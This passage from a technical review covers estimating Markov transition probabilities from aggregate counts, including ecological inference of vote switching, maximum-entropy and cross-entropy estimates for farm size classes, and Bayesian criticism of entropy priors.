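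MacRae's model relies on strong assumptions in place of records of who moved. It assumes that the listed covariates account for every change in the matrix, act through the logit curve, and have constant coefficients. If an unlisted factor shifts the probabilities, the estimates go wrong in the same way as estimates that assume a constant matrix.

### The likelihood of the counts

MacRae also worked out the exact probability of a series of counts. For example, suppose six of ten farms are in state 1 and four are in state 2, and five are in state 1 at the next date. Between one and five of the original six must have stayed, so five different flow tables fit the totals. If farms stay in state 1 with probability a = 0.75 and move there from state 2 with probability b = 0.25, the most likely table has four staying and one joining, with probability 0.125. The next most likely has five staying and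 none joining, with probability 0.113. The probabilities of all five tables add up to 0.267, the probability of the observed count.

In general, if N_ij is the number of individuals who go from i to j and n_i(t) is the count in state i, the likelihood is

L = Π_t Σ_N Π_i [ n_i(t)! Π_j P(i,j,t)^N_ij / N_ij! ],

where the sum for each period runs over every flow table N whose row totals are the counts at t and whose column totals are the counts at t + 1.

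That sum quickly becomes very long. For three states and 200 individuals spread about evenly, Storm, Heckelei and Mittelhammer (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of non-stationary Markov models combining micro and macro data*, put the number of tables at more than 2.5 million for a single period. Doubling the population multiplies that number by about 16. With two states, the number of tables never exceeds the number of individuals plus one. Ten Cate (2014), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Markov chain model with macro data*, fitted nine transitions of 22,000 people each in under ten seconds on a 2010 computer. MacRae suggested in 1977 that weighted least squares might balance accuracy and computing effort better, but ten Cate argues that this is no longer a reason to prefer it when there are only two states.

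For larger problems, analysts use an approximation that Hawkes introduced in 1969 and Brown and Payne developed in 1986. Each row of the flow table is a multinomial draw, and with many individuals a multinomial draw is close to a normal one. The rows are independent, and a sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so the new counts are approximately normal too. No list of tables is necessary. In the two-state case, the count in state 1 has mean and variance

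m = n_1 a + n_2 b,
V = n_1 a(1 − a) + n_2 b(1 − b),

and the log-likelihood, apart from a constant, is

−½ Σ_t { log V(t) + [n_1(t+1) − m(t)]² / V(t) }.

With more states, V becomes a table of variances and covariances. The approximation can be good even for tiny populations. For the ten farms it gives 0.273, compared with the exact 0.267. It is less reliable when some states hold only a few individuals. It also avoids overstating the variance, as the simpler likelihood of the 1960s did.

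Using the correct variance does not make up for missing equations, and it can lead to a wrong estimate. After the single transition from 600 farms in state 1 to 550, every pair in the feasible set predicts a mean of 550, but V is 187.5 for the true pair and 46 for a = 0.917 and b = 0. A smaller variance makes the observed count more probable, so the maximum likelihood estimate is a = 0.917 and b = 0, a matrix in which no farm ever moves from state 2 to state 1. Forcina (2025), in *The Marginal Likelihood of two-way tables and Ecological Inference*, proves a general version of this. For one pair of totals and any number of states, the likelihood peaks at extreme tables, in which the starting state predicts the final one as closely as the totals allow. Increasing the population does not move the peaks away from these extremes.

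### Full counts and repeated samples

The likelihood above requires full counts, which include every member of the population. Once the latest full count is known, earlier ones do not help predict the next. But the shares often come from a survey that questions a fresh sample each time. The latest sample only estimates the latest shares, so older samples still help. MacRae therefore treated this as a separate problem and proposed a simplified likelihood that uses only part of the information.

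Treating samples as full counts overstates how often people change state. Suppose the true share of state 1 varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and is estimated each year from a new sample of 1,000 people. Sampling error also has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so half of the variance in the measured shares is noise. Regressing each share on the previous year's gives about half the true slope a − b, or 0.25 instead of 0.5. If the average share is 0.5, this means a = 0.625 and b = 0.375, so 37.5 percent of people appear to move each year instead of 25 percent.

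The opposite mistake is to treat full counts as separate samples. Pelzer and colleagues did this with Dutch employment data, and their model with constant rates greatly overestimated movement in and out of work. Ten Cate applied the likelihood for full counts to the same yearly percentages, so that each year started from the share observed the year before. The estimates were far lower, at 10.5 percent a year for entry and 8.5 percent for exit.

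ten Cate then kept the percentages and changed only the supposed number of women. With 220 women in place of 2,200, the estimates fell to 4.6 percent for entry and 1.6 percent for exit, while least squares gave about 12 and 10 percent whatever the number. The likely reason is that 220 women moving at the higher rates would produce a bumpier series than the one observed. Chance fluctuations therefore carry some information about movement, which later methods exploit.

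### Pooling districts

An analyst who has only two dates can gain equations by dividing the population into districts. Suppose that one district goes from a share of 0.60 to 0.55 and another from 0.30 to 0.40. If both share the same matrix, then

0.60a + 0.40b = 0.55 and 0.30a + 0.70b = 0.40,

and the only solution is a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. The equations are also much less fragile than those from successive years, because districts usually differ more from one another than one year does from the next. If the last share is 0.005 too high, a falls to 0.743 and b rises to 0.26. The same error in the series that began 0.60, 0.55 gave 0.71 and 0.31.

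As with periods, K starting states require at least K districts with linearly independent starting shares. Ten Cate found that Markov chain researchers and ecological inference researchers had derived the same likelihood and regression while hardly citing each other.

Pooling is used mainly to study voter transitions. The starting states are the parties in one election, with abstention as an extra state, and the final states are the parties in the next. Officials publish the totals for each polling station. Forcina simulated 60 stations of 40 voters each, choosing among three options, with true probabilities between 0.21 and 0.49. When he kept the stations separate, his exact likelihood estimated every entry to within 0.06 of its true value. When he merged them into one pair of totals, almost every estimate was at or near 0 or 1. The method mattered much less than the number of stations.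 The typical error was 0.0537 for the exact likelihood, 0.0549 for a modified form of Brown and Payne's method and 0.0551 for plain regression. The exact method is impractical for real polling stations, which have about 800 voters on average.

Stations are unlikely to all have exactly the same matrix. Brown and Payne therefore modeled each station's rows as draws from a common Dirichlet distribution. This also allows for voters who influence one another, which contagion models develop further. In 1997 the political scientist Gary King used a similar model for two groups and two outcomes, with a normal distribution truncated at 0 and 1. These models can give estimates for individual districts as well as an average.

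### When districts differ systematically

Random differences between districts do little harm to the estimates, but differences connected with the starting shares do a great deal. For example, suppose state 1 starts with 30, 50 and 70 percent of the farms in three districts of equal size. The probability of staying in state 1 rises slightly with its starting share, from 0.71 to 0.75 to 0.79, and b is 0.25 everywhere. The next shares are 0.388, 0.500 and 0.628. A regression that assumes one matrix gives a = 0.805 and b = 0.205 and predicts all three shares to within about half a percentage point. But it estimates that 20 percent of farms move, when the true figure is over 24 percent. Adding more districts of the same kind would shrink the standard errors without correcting this error.

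Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, give the exact condition required, which is that the average probabilities do not depend on a district's starting shares or size. They show that King's model needs this condition as much as simple regression does, because the model draws each district's probabilities from a common distribution independently of the district's composition.

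The 1968 presidential election shows how badly regression can fail. The segregationist George Wallace did worse in South Carolina counties with more Black residents, but better in such counties in North Carolina. A regression on the North Carolina counties would therefore suggest that Black voters favoured him, yet in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3 percent of Black voters said they had voted for him. White voters in North Carolina supported Wallace more strongly in counties with more Black residents.

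If a measured covariate accounts for the connection, the analyst can multiply it by the starting shares and add the products to the regression, as with a price in a time series. The condition then has to hold only among districts with the same value of the covariate. But a covariate that closely follows the starting shares leaves little variation to estimate from. Kuriwaki and McCartan give the example of the proportion of each county's population enslaved in 1860. Including it would make the condition more plausible for the Wallace vote, but it predicts the Black share of the population so well that the regression becomes unstable.

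The totals alone may not reveal which assumption is right. Ten Cate fitted two models to turnout in Marion County, Indiana. In one, the turnout rate in every precinct was 26 percent for Black residents and 33 percent for others. In the other, race made no difference to a person's chance of voting, but everyone in a precinct was less likely to vote if more of its residents were Black. The second model had the higher likelihood, but both imply nearly the same relation between the totals, so the comparison depends largely on technical details such as the assumed variance.

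### Estimates of vote switching, 2025 and 2026

Recent estimators differ mainly in how they measure the gap between observed and predicted totals. *The evolving categories multinomial distribution* (2025) uses a normal approximation to estimate how voters move between the rounds of an election. Pavía and Forcina (2026), in *A new method of Ecological Inference based on the Cressie–Read power divergence*, estimate one matrix for all polling stations by minimising a measure of discrepancy with an adjustable parameter, λ. At λ = 0 their estimate matches the one from the simple likelihood of the 1960s, but they calculate its standard errors from the correct variance. They prove that λ does not affect the precision of the estimates in large electorates. Their results are theoretical and assume that voters choose independently and that the matrix is the same at every station.

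Another approach is to pool only polling stations that are likely to be alike. *A small-area ecological approach for estimating vote changes and their determinants* (Bracalente, Forcina and Falocci, 2025) divides the Italian region of Umbria into 19 small areas, estimates a separate matrix of vote flows between the 2018 and 2022 elections for each, and then relates the estimated flows to local conditions. Economic disadvantage was associated mainly with moves from abstention and the far-right Lega to the nationalist party that won, while moves from the opposing camp were more closely associated with cultural factors such as low social capital. The areas have to be small enough for their voters to behave alike, but large enough to contain many polling stations. Any bias in the estimated flows carries over into the analysis of local conditions, which treats the flows as data.

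Nobody can check such estimates directly, because ballots are secret. Surveys that ask people how they voted last time are an unreliable check. Bracalente and colleagues cite a Norwegian study that compared voters' answers just after an election with their recollections four years later. About 25 percent of the later answers were wrong, rising to 40 percent among people who had switched parties and 70 percent among those who had not voted. When survey results differ from estimates based on the totals, as they often did for the Italian elections of 2006 and 2008, either may be wrong.

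The closest thing to a test comes from two contests on the same ballot. Kuriwaki and McCartan used anonymous records of individual ballots from 63 American congressional districts in 2020 to count exactly how many people voted for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's House candidate. The overall rate was 5.2 percent. A regression on precinct totals alone, without covariates, was wrong by an average of 3.4 points and tended to underestimate ticket splitting. King's model and a count model of the Brown and Payne type also underestimated it. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16 percent of Biden's voters chose the Republican for the House, but the regression line gave 9 percent. It also implied that 102 percent of Trump's voters chose the Republican.

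A method that the political scientist Søren Thomsen proposed in 1987 had the smallest errors. It assumes that each voter's leanings in the two contests follow a joint normal distribution, and estimates the correlation from the district shares. According to *Ecological inference under unfavorable conditions*, earlier work had also found the method's estimates of switching between elections close to those from individual data. But it handles only two options in each contest, and it too underestimated ticket splitting.

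The ballot records show why the methods err in the same direction. Both Biden's and Trump's voters were least likely to split their tickets in precincts where almost everyone voted for their candidate. Those precincts have the most influence on the regression line, as the three farm districts did on a smaller scale. Covariates such as income and population density improved the estimates only modestly. The precinct's own mix of voters matters most, but a regression that controls for it has hardly any variation left from which to estimate the switching.

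## Choosing one matrix by maximum entropy, from the 1990s

Pooling districts requires published counts for each district. A national farm census often yields one short series with more size classes than transitions, and then many matrices fit the counts equally well. In the 1990s econometricians proposed choosing, from the matrices that fit, the most uniform one or, if the analyst has a prior matrix, the one nearest to it. T. C. Lee and George Judge, who had developed the Bayesian estimators of 1968 with Arnold Zellner, applied this rule to transition matrices in 1996. In the same year Amos Golan, Judge and Douglas Miller made it widely known with their book *Maximum Entropy Econometrics*.

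### The most uniform matrix that fits

The measure of uniformity comes from the information theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948. The entropy of row i of a transition matrix is

H_i = −Σ_j P(i,j) ln P(i,j).

Entropy is 0 when one entry is 1, so that the next state is certain, and reaches its maximum of ln K when all K entries are equal. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed using entropy for inference. Golan (2006), in *Information and Entropy Econometrics*, illustrates the idea with a problem from Jaynes's lectures. Somebody throws a die a million times and reports only the average, say 4, where a fair die would give 3.5. The probabilities of the six faces are unknown, and there are only two equations, one for the average and one for the sum of the probabilities. The distribution with the highest entropy is 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.17, 0.21 and 0.25 for faces 1 to 6. Golan argues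 for this choice on the grounds that researchers should extract the information in the data while assuming as little as possible beyond it.

For a transition matrix, the rule is to maximise the sum of the row entropies while satisfying the basic equation for every state and transition and keeping each row's sum at 1. Entropy is strictly concave, so there is only one maximum even when the feasible set is large. The solution has the form

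P(i,j) = exp(Σ_t s_i(t) λ_j(t)) / Σ_h exp(Σ_t s_i(t) λ_h(t)).

Each λ_j(t) is the Lagrange multiplier for the basic equation for state j in transition t, and a computer adjusts the multipliers until all the equations hold. The formula looks like a row of MacRae's logit model, with starting shares in place of covariates. Every entry is positive, so the matrix avoids the spurious zeros of restricted least squares, but it also gives a positive probability to transitions that never happen.

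For the single transition from 0.60 to 0.55, the formula reduces to a = 1/(1 + e^(−0.6μ)) and b = 1/(1 + e^(−0.4μ)), where μ is the difference between the two multipliers. The equation holds at μ = 0.386, which gives a = 0.56 and b = 0.54. These values imply that 48 percent of the population changes state each period, when the true figure is 25 percent. The extra movement comes from the maximum entropy rule rather than the counts, because the rule favors uniform rows, in which people often change state.

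SAS's *The ENTROPY Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics package, tests the method on four companies that gain and lose customers according to a known matrix. SAS uses a slight variant of the formula, which scores each entry together with one minus that entry. The table gives the probability that a customer of each company will be with company 1, 2, 3 or 4 in the next period.

| Customer's company, with its starting share | True probabilities | Estimated from one transition | Estimated from two transitions |
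|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (40%) | 0.70, 0.10, 0, 0.20 | 0.46, 0.27, 0.12, 0.14 | 0.72, 0.08, 0.00, 0.19 |
| 2 (30%) | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10, 0 | 0.41, 0.27, 0.15, 0.17 | 0.36, 0.54, 0.10, 0.01 |
| 3 (20%) | 0, 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 0.36, 0.27, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.03, 0.37, 0.60, 0.00 |
| 4 (10%) | 0.10, 0, 0, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 | 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.90 |

With data from one transition, all four rows of the estimated matrix are close to the new market shares of 41, 27, 15 and 17 percent, so the estimate hardly depends on which company a customer started with. Adding the second transition improves the estimate greatly, although there are still only six independent equations for twelve unknowns. Most of the improvement comes from requiring that probabilities not be negative. Because the true matrix has six zeros, this requirement keeps any other matrix that fits the data close to it. For example, any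 valid matrix that fits both transitions must give company 4 a retention rate of at least 0.90. SAS warns that matrices with fewer zeros generally need more transitions.

The smallest company also has the most uniform row after one transition. The formula multiplies each multiplier by the state's starting share, so a state with few individuals has small exponents, and the counts barely shift its row away from uniform. In farm data this often affects the largest size classes, whose growth interests forecasters most.

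Biologists face the same problem with animals that they can classify, for example as breeding or not breeding, but cannot recognise individually. Often they have counts for only two dates, a case for which earlier work had suggested maximum entropy. Cooch and Link (1999), in *Estimating transition probabilities in unmarked populations*, objected that this approach rests on a limiting assumption. They also showed that it predicts realised rates, the proportions of animals that made each transition between the two dates, but does not estimate the underlying probabilities, which are needed to forecast the next period.

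Treating the outcome that can happen in the most ways as the most probable assumes that each farm is equally likely to end in either state. In the earlier example of ten farms, six start in state 1 and five end there. There are 252 ways to choose the five, and in 120 of them exactly three of the original six stayed, more than for any other number of stayers. But with a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, the most probable number of stayers is four, and three has a probability of only 0.028.

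### Prior matrices and error supports

An analyst who does not believe that half the farms move every year can replace the uniform matrix with a prior matrix Q. The rule then minimises the cross-entropy,

Σ_i Σ_j P(i,j) ln[P(i,j)/Q(i,j)],

which is zero when P equals Q and positive otherwise. The solution is the earlier formula with each exponential multiplied by Q(i,j):

P(i,j) = Q(i,j) exp(Σ_t s_i(t) λ_j(t)) / Σ_h Q(i,h) exp(Σ_t s_i(t) λ_h(t)).

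A uniform Q gives maximum entropy again. The table applies three priors to the transition from 0.60 to 0.55.

| Prior (a, b) | Estimate (a, b) | Population that changes state | Forecast of the next share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (0.5, 0.5) | 0.56, 0.54 | 48% | 0.549 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.79, 0.19 | 20% | 0.520 |
| 0.3, 0.9 | 0.31, 0.90 | 77% | 0.580 |
| True values (0.75, 0.25) | | 25% | 0.525 |

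All three estimates fit the two known shares exactly, so the counts give no reason to prefer one. The distance from prior to estimate does not help either, because the second and third priors both miss the observed share by one percentage point and need only a tiny adjustment. A third count would distinguish between them, but it would also give the two-state problem as many equations as unknowns.

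Real counts contain errors, and usually no matrix fits a long series exactly. Golan, Judge and Miller's generalised version therefore adds an error to each basic equation and treats the error as an unknown too. The analyst chooses a few possible values for it, called support points, such as −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the method estimates a weight for each. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would make the error 0.03. The full problem is to minimise

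Σ_i Σ_j P(i,j) ln[P(i,j)/Q(i,j)] + Σ_t Σ_j Σ_m w_jm(t) ln[w_jm(t)/u_m]

subject to

s_j(t+1) = Σ_i s_i(t) P(i,j) + Σ_m v_m w_jm(t),

where the v_m are the support points, the w_jm(t) are the estimated weights and the u_m are the prior weights, usually equal. The rows of P and each set of weights must sum to 1. The method thus trades errors in the equations against departures from the prior matrix, at a rate that depends on how far apart the analyst places the support points.

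That choice can matter more than the data. The shares 0.60, 0.55 and 0.525 determine a = 0.75 and b = 0.25 exactly. With a uniform prior and support points of −0.01, 0 and 0.01, the method gives close estimates, a = 0.74 and b = 0.27. With support points of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, it gives a = 0.57 and b = 0.49, because the method can attribute the fall in the share to error and stay near the uniform matrix.

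Wide supports offer some protection against noise. For the noisy series 0.51, 0.505 and 0.512, restricted least squares gave a = 0.03 and b = 1.00, which implies that nearly all of the population moves each period. The same wide supports give about 0.51 for both, which is still far from the truth but implies that only half the population moves.

### Danish pig farms, 1984 to 1998

Karantininis applied the method to Danish pig farms, a problem with far too many unknowns for least squares. The number of farms fell from 46,094 in 1984 to 17,689 in 1998. Karantininis used 18 size classes and added a nineteenth state for farms outside the industry. The 18 classes and 14 transitions supply 252 data points for more than 300 unknown probabilities. The published data are sparser than that, because Danish statisticians changed the class limits in the 1990s. Until 1994 they published a single figure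 for all farms with 1,000 pigs or more, and from 1996 they merged most of the small classes. Fewer than 190 of the 270 yearly counts were published, and Karantininis estimated the rest by entropy as well.

Two measures summarise the results. Normalised entropy is the matrix's entropy divided by its largest possible value, so it is 1 for a uniform matrix and 0 for one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. The pseudo-R² measures explanatory power on a scale from 0 to 1.

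| Model | Normalised entropy | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|
| Constant matrix, uniform prior | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| With covariates | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| With covariates and a prior that limits jumps between classes | 0.505 | 0.49 |

The estimated constant matrix was nearly uniform, which implies that a farm with a dozen pigs is almost as likely to have ten thousand next year as to stay small. Karantininis concluded that the counts contained too little information to move the estimates away from the uniform prior. The error supports may also have contributed, as in the two-state example.

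The ten covariates included the prices of pork, milk and feed and the interest rate. Karantininis multiplied each year's basic equations by the value of a covariate and summed them over the years to get one equation per state for each covariate. Although the model was meant to let the matrix vary, this version estimates one matrix for the whole period and uses the covariates to weight the years. The effects of ten covariates are hard to separate with only 14 transitions, and some of the estimates are implausible. For example, they imply that a 1 percent rise in the price of pig feed would more than double the number of farms with 30 to 49 pigs.

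The model with covariates also implied that large farms often shrank. Karantininis built a prior instead of forbidding such moves. Each entry started at 1/19. Karantininis then set moves of more than five size classes to 0 and added the leftover probability to staying in the same class. The estimates kept much of the prior's structure, which Karantininis took as a sign that the data supported it.

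The formula for the solution undermines this argument. It multiplies each prior entry by a positive number, so an entry that is 0 in the prior is 0 in the estimate whatever the counts are. The prior assigns probability 0 to 156 of the 324 moves between size classes, and all 156 are still 0 in the estimated matrix.

The improvement in the pseudo-R² is not evidence for the prior either. In all three models, the pseudo-R² is within 0.01 of one minus the normalised entropy, so it measures how far the matrix is from uniform, not how well it predicts the counts. By a rough calculation, the prior itself has a normalised entropy of about 0.6, so it would have a pseudo-R² of about 0.4 before any of the Danish farm data were used.

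Only the entries that were free to vary can be informative. For most of the permitted moves between classes, the prior probability was 0.053 and the estimate was within one standard deviation of it. The standard deviations are large, typically 0.07 to 0.08. For farms with 10,000 pigs or more, of which there were 18 in 1998, the estimated probability of staying in the class was 0.70, compared with 0.68 in the prior. But the counts changed some entries considerably. The probability of staying in the class with 1,000 to 1,499 pigs rose from 0.42 in the prior to 0.77, a change of more than four standard deviations.

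One of the study's policy conclusions depends on entries that the counts determine poorly. Karantininis estimated that farms with 10 to 29 pigs had less than a 2 percent chance of closing in a year, and advised policymakers that small farms decline in number but do not disappear. The same row of the matrix gives these farms a 37 percent chance of moving up to a larger class each year, although the industry was losing more than 6 percent of its farms annually. It is at least as plausible that many of them closed instead. The counts alone are not enough to distinguish closure from growth when other farms are leaving the larger classes, and the prior had already given these farms a 26 percent chance of growing.

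### Priors taken from earlier studies

The prior for the Danish farms was a guess about what farms usually do. Tonini and Jongeneel (2007), in *Modelling the Dairy Farm Size Distribution in Poland*, instead based their prior on transition probabilities reported in 13 earlier studies of farms and firms. They also set the width of the error supports separately for each class, at three standard deviations of its share. They argued that a single width for all classes can be too wide for a class whose share hardly varies, and that the estimates for that class then revert to the prior.

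They had Polish counts for eight herd sizes from 1995 to 2006. In the five dairy studies they listed, an average of 82.5 percent of farms stayed in the same class from one period to the next, so they set the prior probability of staying at 0.80 for the smaller classes and 0.90 for the larger ones. They set the yearly chance of leaving the industry at 20 percent for farms with one cow, 15 percent for those with two and 10 percent for those with three to nine. Farms above that size could only stay or grow, and those below it could only stay, shrink or close. No farm could enter the industry.

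The average of 82.5 percent mixes different time spans, as Tonini and Jongeneel acknowledged. Two of the five dairy studies measured moves over five or six years, and the three annual ones average 89 percent. A farm type that keeps 69 percent of its farms after five years, as in one of the longer studies, loses only about 7 percent a year if none return. Some of the 13 results were also estimated from aggregate counts, so a prior taken from the literature may not be based on observed moves of individual farms. One of these results was Karantininis's matrix, which already contained a prior. The figures listed for its smallest and largest classes are actually the lowest and highest values for any class.

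Here the counts could correct one part of the prior. About 65 percent of Polish dairy farms had one or two cows in 2005, so the prior implied that exits among these farms alone would remove about a tenth of all farms each year. The number of farms actually fell by 51 percent in ten years, or about 7 percent a year. Because the model allows no entry, this decline determines the total number of exits but not which classes they came from.

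The version of the study published in *Applied Economics*, *The distribution of dairy farm size in Poland* (2009), projected fewer dairy farms overall, more medium and large ones, and a slow exit of subsistence farms. It also projected that Polish milk production would exceed the European Union's quota if policy stayed the same. The prior alone would have produced fewer small farms and growth among the larger ones, so the direction of these projections is weak evidence about Poland. The pace of the decline depends more on the counts.

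### The dispute over priors

The most detailed criticism came from agricultural economists who used Bayesian methods. Heckelei, Mittelhammer and Jansson (2008), in *A Bayesian Alternative to Generalized Cross Entropy Solutions for Underdetermined Econometric Models*, showed that an entropy estimate is the peak of a Bayesian posterior distribution with a particular prior. Take a single probability a. Maximising its entropy is the same as maximising

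a^(−a) (1 − a)^(−(1−a)).

As a prior density, this is about 1.2 at a = 0.5 and 0.6 at a = 0 and a = 1. An analyst who chooses maximum entropy to avoid making assumptions is therefore still assuming that values near 0.5 are twice as likely as values near 0 or 1. For a row of 19 states, the density is 19 times higher at the uniform row than at a row where the next state is certain.

This prior is weak. Near its peak, it carries about as much information as one imaginary individual in each row, divided evenly between staying and moving. But all pairs on the feasible line have the same likelihood, so even a weak prior decides between them. Heckelei and colleagues accepted the use of a prior, since nobody can pick a point from the feasible set without one, but they objected that the support points, prior weights and entropy formula combine into a prior that the analyst never sees. SAS's *Generalized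 Maximum Entropy*, from the same software manual, also describes supports and weights as defining a prior distribution.

They also showed that the entropy formula itself contributes little. One of their examples is a four-by-four accounting table, which has the same mathematical structure as a single transition between four states. They estimated it by cross-entropy and by a Bayesian method with a normal prior centred on the matrix that cross-entropy used as its prior. The two estimates differed by no more than 0.003 in any entry. Both were good because the prior matrix was a slightly perturbed copy of the true one.

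Two of the same economists, working with Hugo Storm, applied the argument to transition matrices. Storm and colleagues objected that the error supports fix in advance how much of the variation in the shares counts as signal and how much as noise, and that the method cannot express ignorance. A German research project that began in 2011, DFG's *Development of a Bayesian estimator for non-stationary Markov transition probabilities*, set out to replace cross-entropy because of how it handles prior information, which the project called the method's greatest drawback.

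A Bayesian can express ignorance by weighting every pair on the feasible line equally and reporting the average. For the transition from 0.60 to 0.55, the average is a = 0.58 and b = 0.50, which is hardly closer to the truth than the entropy estimate. But the posterior distribution also shows that a could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.917, a range the entropy estimate doesn't provide unless the analyst calculates the bounds separately.

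Those who favour entropy have long replied that their rule adds less information than any alternative. *Information Recovery in a Dynamic Statistical Markov Model* (2015), which takes this position, extends the approach to matrices that change with covariates and uses uniform reference weights expressly to keep subjective information out. It proves that the estimates approach the true probabilities in long series, provided that those probabilities have the same exponential form as the solution. This condition is demanding because it makes the chance of leaving a state depend on how many individuals are in it.

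Golan and Perloff (2025) give the most recent defence of maximum entropy in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Partially Identified Problems*. They cite axioms from which other researchers, beginning with John Shore and Rodney Johnson in 1980, derived the rule. One axiom requires that two unrelated problems have the same solutions whether the analyst solves them together or separately. They also compare entropy with minimax regret, which picks the answer whose worst possible loss is smallest. The two methods agreed on a problem with missing data, and entropy had the smaller error in 38 of 40 settings of a problem of choosing between two treatments.

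In a third test, Golan and Perloff used entropy and three rival criteria to estimate the probabilities of a six-sided die from its average and, in some runs, its variance. Entropy had the smallest maximum regret in six of seven experiments. But they calculated regret by treating each criterion's answer in turn as correct, so the test shows that the entropy solution is usually the most central of the four, not that it is closest to the true probabilities. None of the tests involved a transition matrix, and Golan and Perloff caution that the results may not hold more generally.

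The axioms are a good argument for how to revise a prior when new facts arrive, but they do not supply the prior. The uniform matrix depends on how the states are defined, so it is not clearly uninformative. Suppose that a statistician splits state 2 into two equal halves, each with 20 percent of the farms at the start and 22.5 percent at the end. No farm has behaved differently, but the maximum entropy estimates for state 1 change from a = 0.56 and b = 0.54 to a = 0.63 and b = 0.43, where b is still the probability of moving into state 1. Census offices choose size classes for convenience, and the Danish office changed its own twice in two years. Weighting each row by its number of farms, as methods based on the entropy of the whole flow table do, removes this dependence but gives a = b = 0.55, which means that a farm's starting state has no effect on where it ends up.

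Philosophers and statisticians also disagree about which principle is more basic. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) lists writers who derive Bayes' theorem from maximum entropy, including Zellner, and others who treat maximum entropy as a special case of Bayesian inference. The disagreement matters little to a forecaster with aggregate counts, because the same priors lead to the same estimates. *Ignoramus Ignorabimus On Uncertainty in Ecological Inference* (2008), a paper on voting data, accepts that no statistical test can check the assumptions behind such estimates. It constructs prediction intervals meant to remain valid when the assumptions are wrong, and tries them on split-ticket voting in New Zealand's 1996 general election.

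By 2012 Heckelei and Andrea Zimmermann had tried another way to make the prior less arbitrary, by calculating it from a sample of farms whose moves between categories were recorded.

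## Adding transitions observed in samples and past records, 1986 to 2016

A small sample of tracked individuals can supply what the counts lack. Take the two-state population whose share of state 1 fell from 0.60 to 0.55, which left a anywhere from 0.25 to 0.917. An interviewer follows 40 people who began in state 1 and finds 30 of them still there. This gives a = 0.75, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/40), or 0.07. The basic equation then gives the other probability,

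b = (0.55 − 0.60a)/0.40 = 0.25,

although nobody has followed anyone from state 2. Any error in a produces an error one and a half times as large in b, so the standard error of b is 0.10.

The interviewer would have done better to follow people from the smaller state. If 10 of 40 people from state 2 move to state 1, then b = 0.25 with a standard error of 0.07, and the equation gives a = 0.75 with a standard error of 0.05. Following 40 people from each state would give standard errors of 0.07 for both probabilities from the sample alone, and 0.04 for a and 0.06 for b when the counts are also used.

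With K states, the counts from one transition leave (K − 1)² free unknowns in the transition matrix. Tracking people who start in every state but one supplies that many probabilities, and the counts then determine the remaining row.

Tracked individuals help most when the population is near its steady state. For the shares 0.51, 0.505 and 0.512 in a population of 2,000, restricted least squares gave a = 0.03 and b = 1.00. If an interviewer had followed 40 people from each state through the first period, and 30 in each group had stayed in the same state, combining these observed transitions with the counts would give a = 0.76 and b = 0.25.

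### People interviewed twice by chance

G. Rosenqvist's dissertation *Micro and macro data in statistical inference on Markov chains* (1986) sketched a way to combine transitions observed in a sample with aggregate counts, using the tracked individuals for the prior and the counts for the likelihood. According to Storm and colleagues, it assumed that the matrix was constant, that both kinds of data were observed on the same dates, and that no one was both tracked and counted.

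Tracking people over time is expensive, but successive surveys sometimes reach the same people by chance. In *Estimating Transition Probabilities from Aggregate Samples Augmented by Haphazard Recaptures*, Hawkins, Eisenfeld and Han (1995) fitted these people's observed transitions together with the surveys' totals, using a form of least squares that always returns valid probabilities. They reported that the recaptures can improve precision dramatically.

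The method needs enough recaptures, meaning people who happen to be in both surveys. If each survey samples n people at random from a population of N, about n²/N people will be in both. Two surveys of 1,000 people share about 200 respondents in a district of 5,000 people, but only two in a city of 500,000. Hawkins and colleagues warned that their method requires a rather high sampling fraction. The required fraction falls as the population grows, because 100 recaptures take a sample of 10 percent in a population of 10,000 and 1 percent in a population of a million. A follow-up, *Estimating Transition Probabilities from Aggregate Samples Augmented by Haphazard Recaptures II*, recommends sampling fractions that fall with population size in this way. It also adds covariates and shows how to estimate transitions within small subgroups of a large sample.

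Hawkins and Han (2000), in *Estimating Transition Probabilities from Aggregate Samples Plus Partial Transition Data*, studied a programme intended to change drug users' risky habits. The two states were knowing and not knowing that sharing unbleached needles is dangerous, and the data came from repeated surveys in one city district. Chance recaptures are a weak source of data in such a setting because the people reached twice are those who stayed in the district and were easy to find, and the first interview may have taught them about bleach. Storm and colleagues add that the linear model quickly becomes unmanageable with more than two states, because the links between the errors multiply.

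### Farm records as an entropy prior

The EU's Farm Accountancy Data Network provided a much larger set of tracked individuals. It collects yearly accounts from a sample of farms, about 57,000 in 2005, which represented some 3 million farms. Many farms stay in the sample for several years, so their changes in specialisation and size are known. Zimmermann and Heckelei (2012), in *Differences of farm structural change across European regions*, used these transitions to form the prior matrix in the cross-entropy method. They sorted farms into ten specialisations and three sizes, added a state for farms outside the industry, and estimated a 31-state matrix for each of 101 regions.

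Each prior probability was the number of sample farms that went from type i to type j, divided by the number that started in type i, with all years from 1990 to 2005 pooled. The sample could not provide prior probabilities of closing, because farms rotate in and out of it, so a farm that disappears may not have closed. Zimmermann and Heckelei therefore gave every farm type in a region the same prior exit rate, calculated from the change in the total number of farms. The estimated exit rates differed considerably between types, so the counts had some influence on them.

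A matrix with 31 states has 930 unknowns, and 15 transitions supply only 450 independent equations. Zimmermann and Heckelei therefore set to 0 the probability of every move that did not appear in the sample. This left every region with more data points than unknowns, but many of the zeros rest on little evidence. The sample had an average of about 19 farms per type and region in 2005, and some types had far fewer. If a type has 50 yearly records, a move that one farm in a hundred makes each year has a 60 percent chance of not appearing in them. A cross-entropy estimate also keeps every zero in its prior. Zimmermann and Heckelei considered their prior less restrictive than the fixed limits in earlier studies because the counts can revise it, but this holds only for the positive entries.

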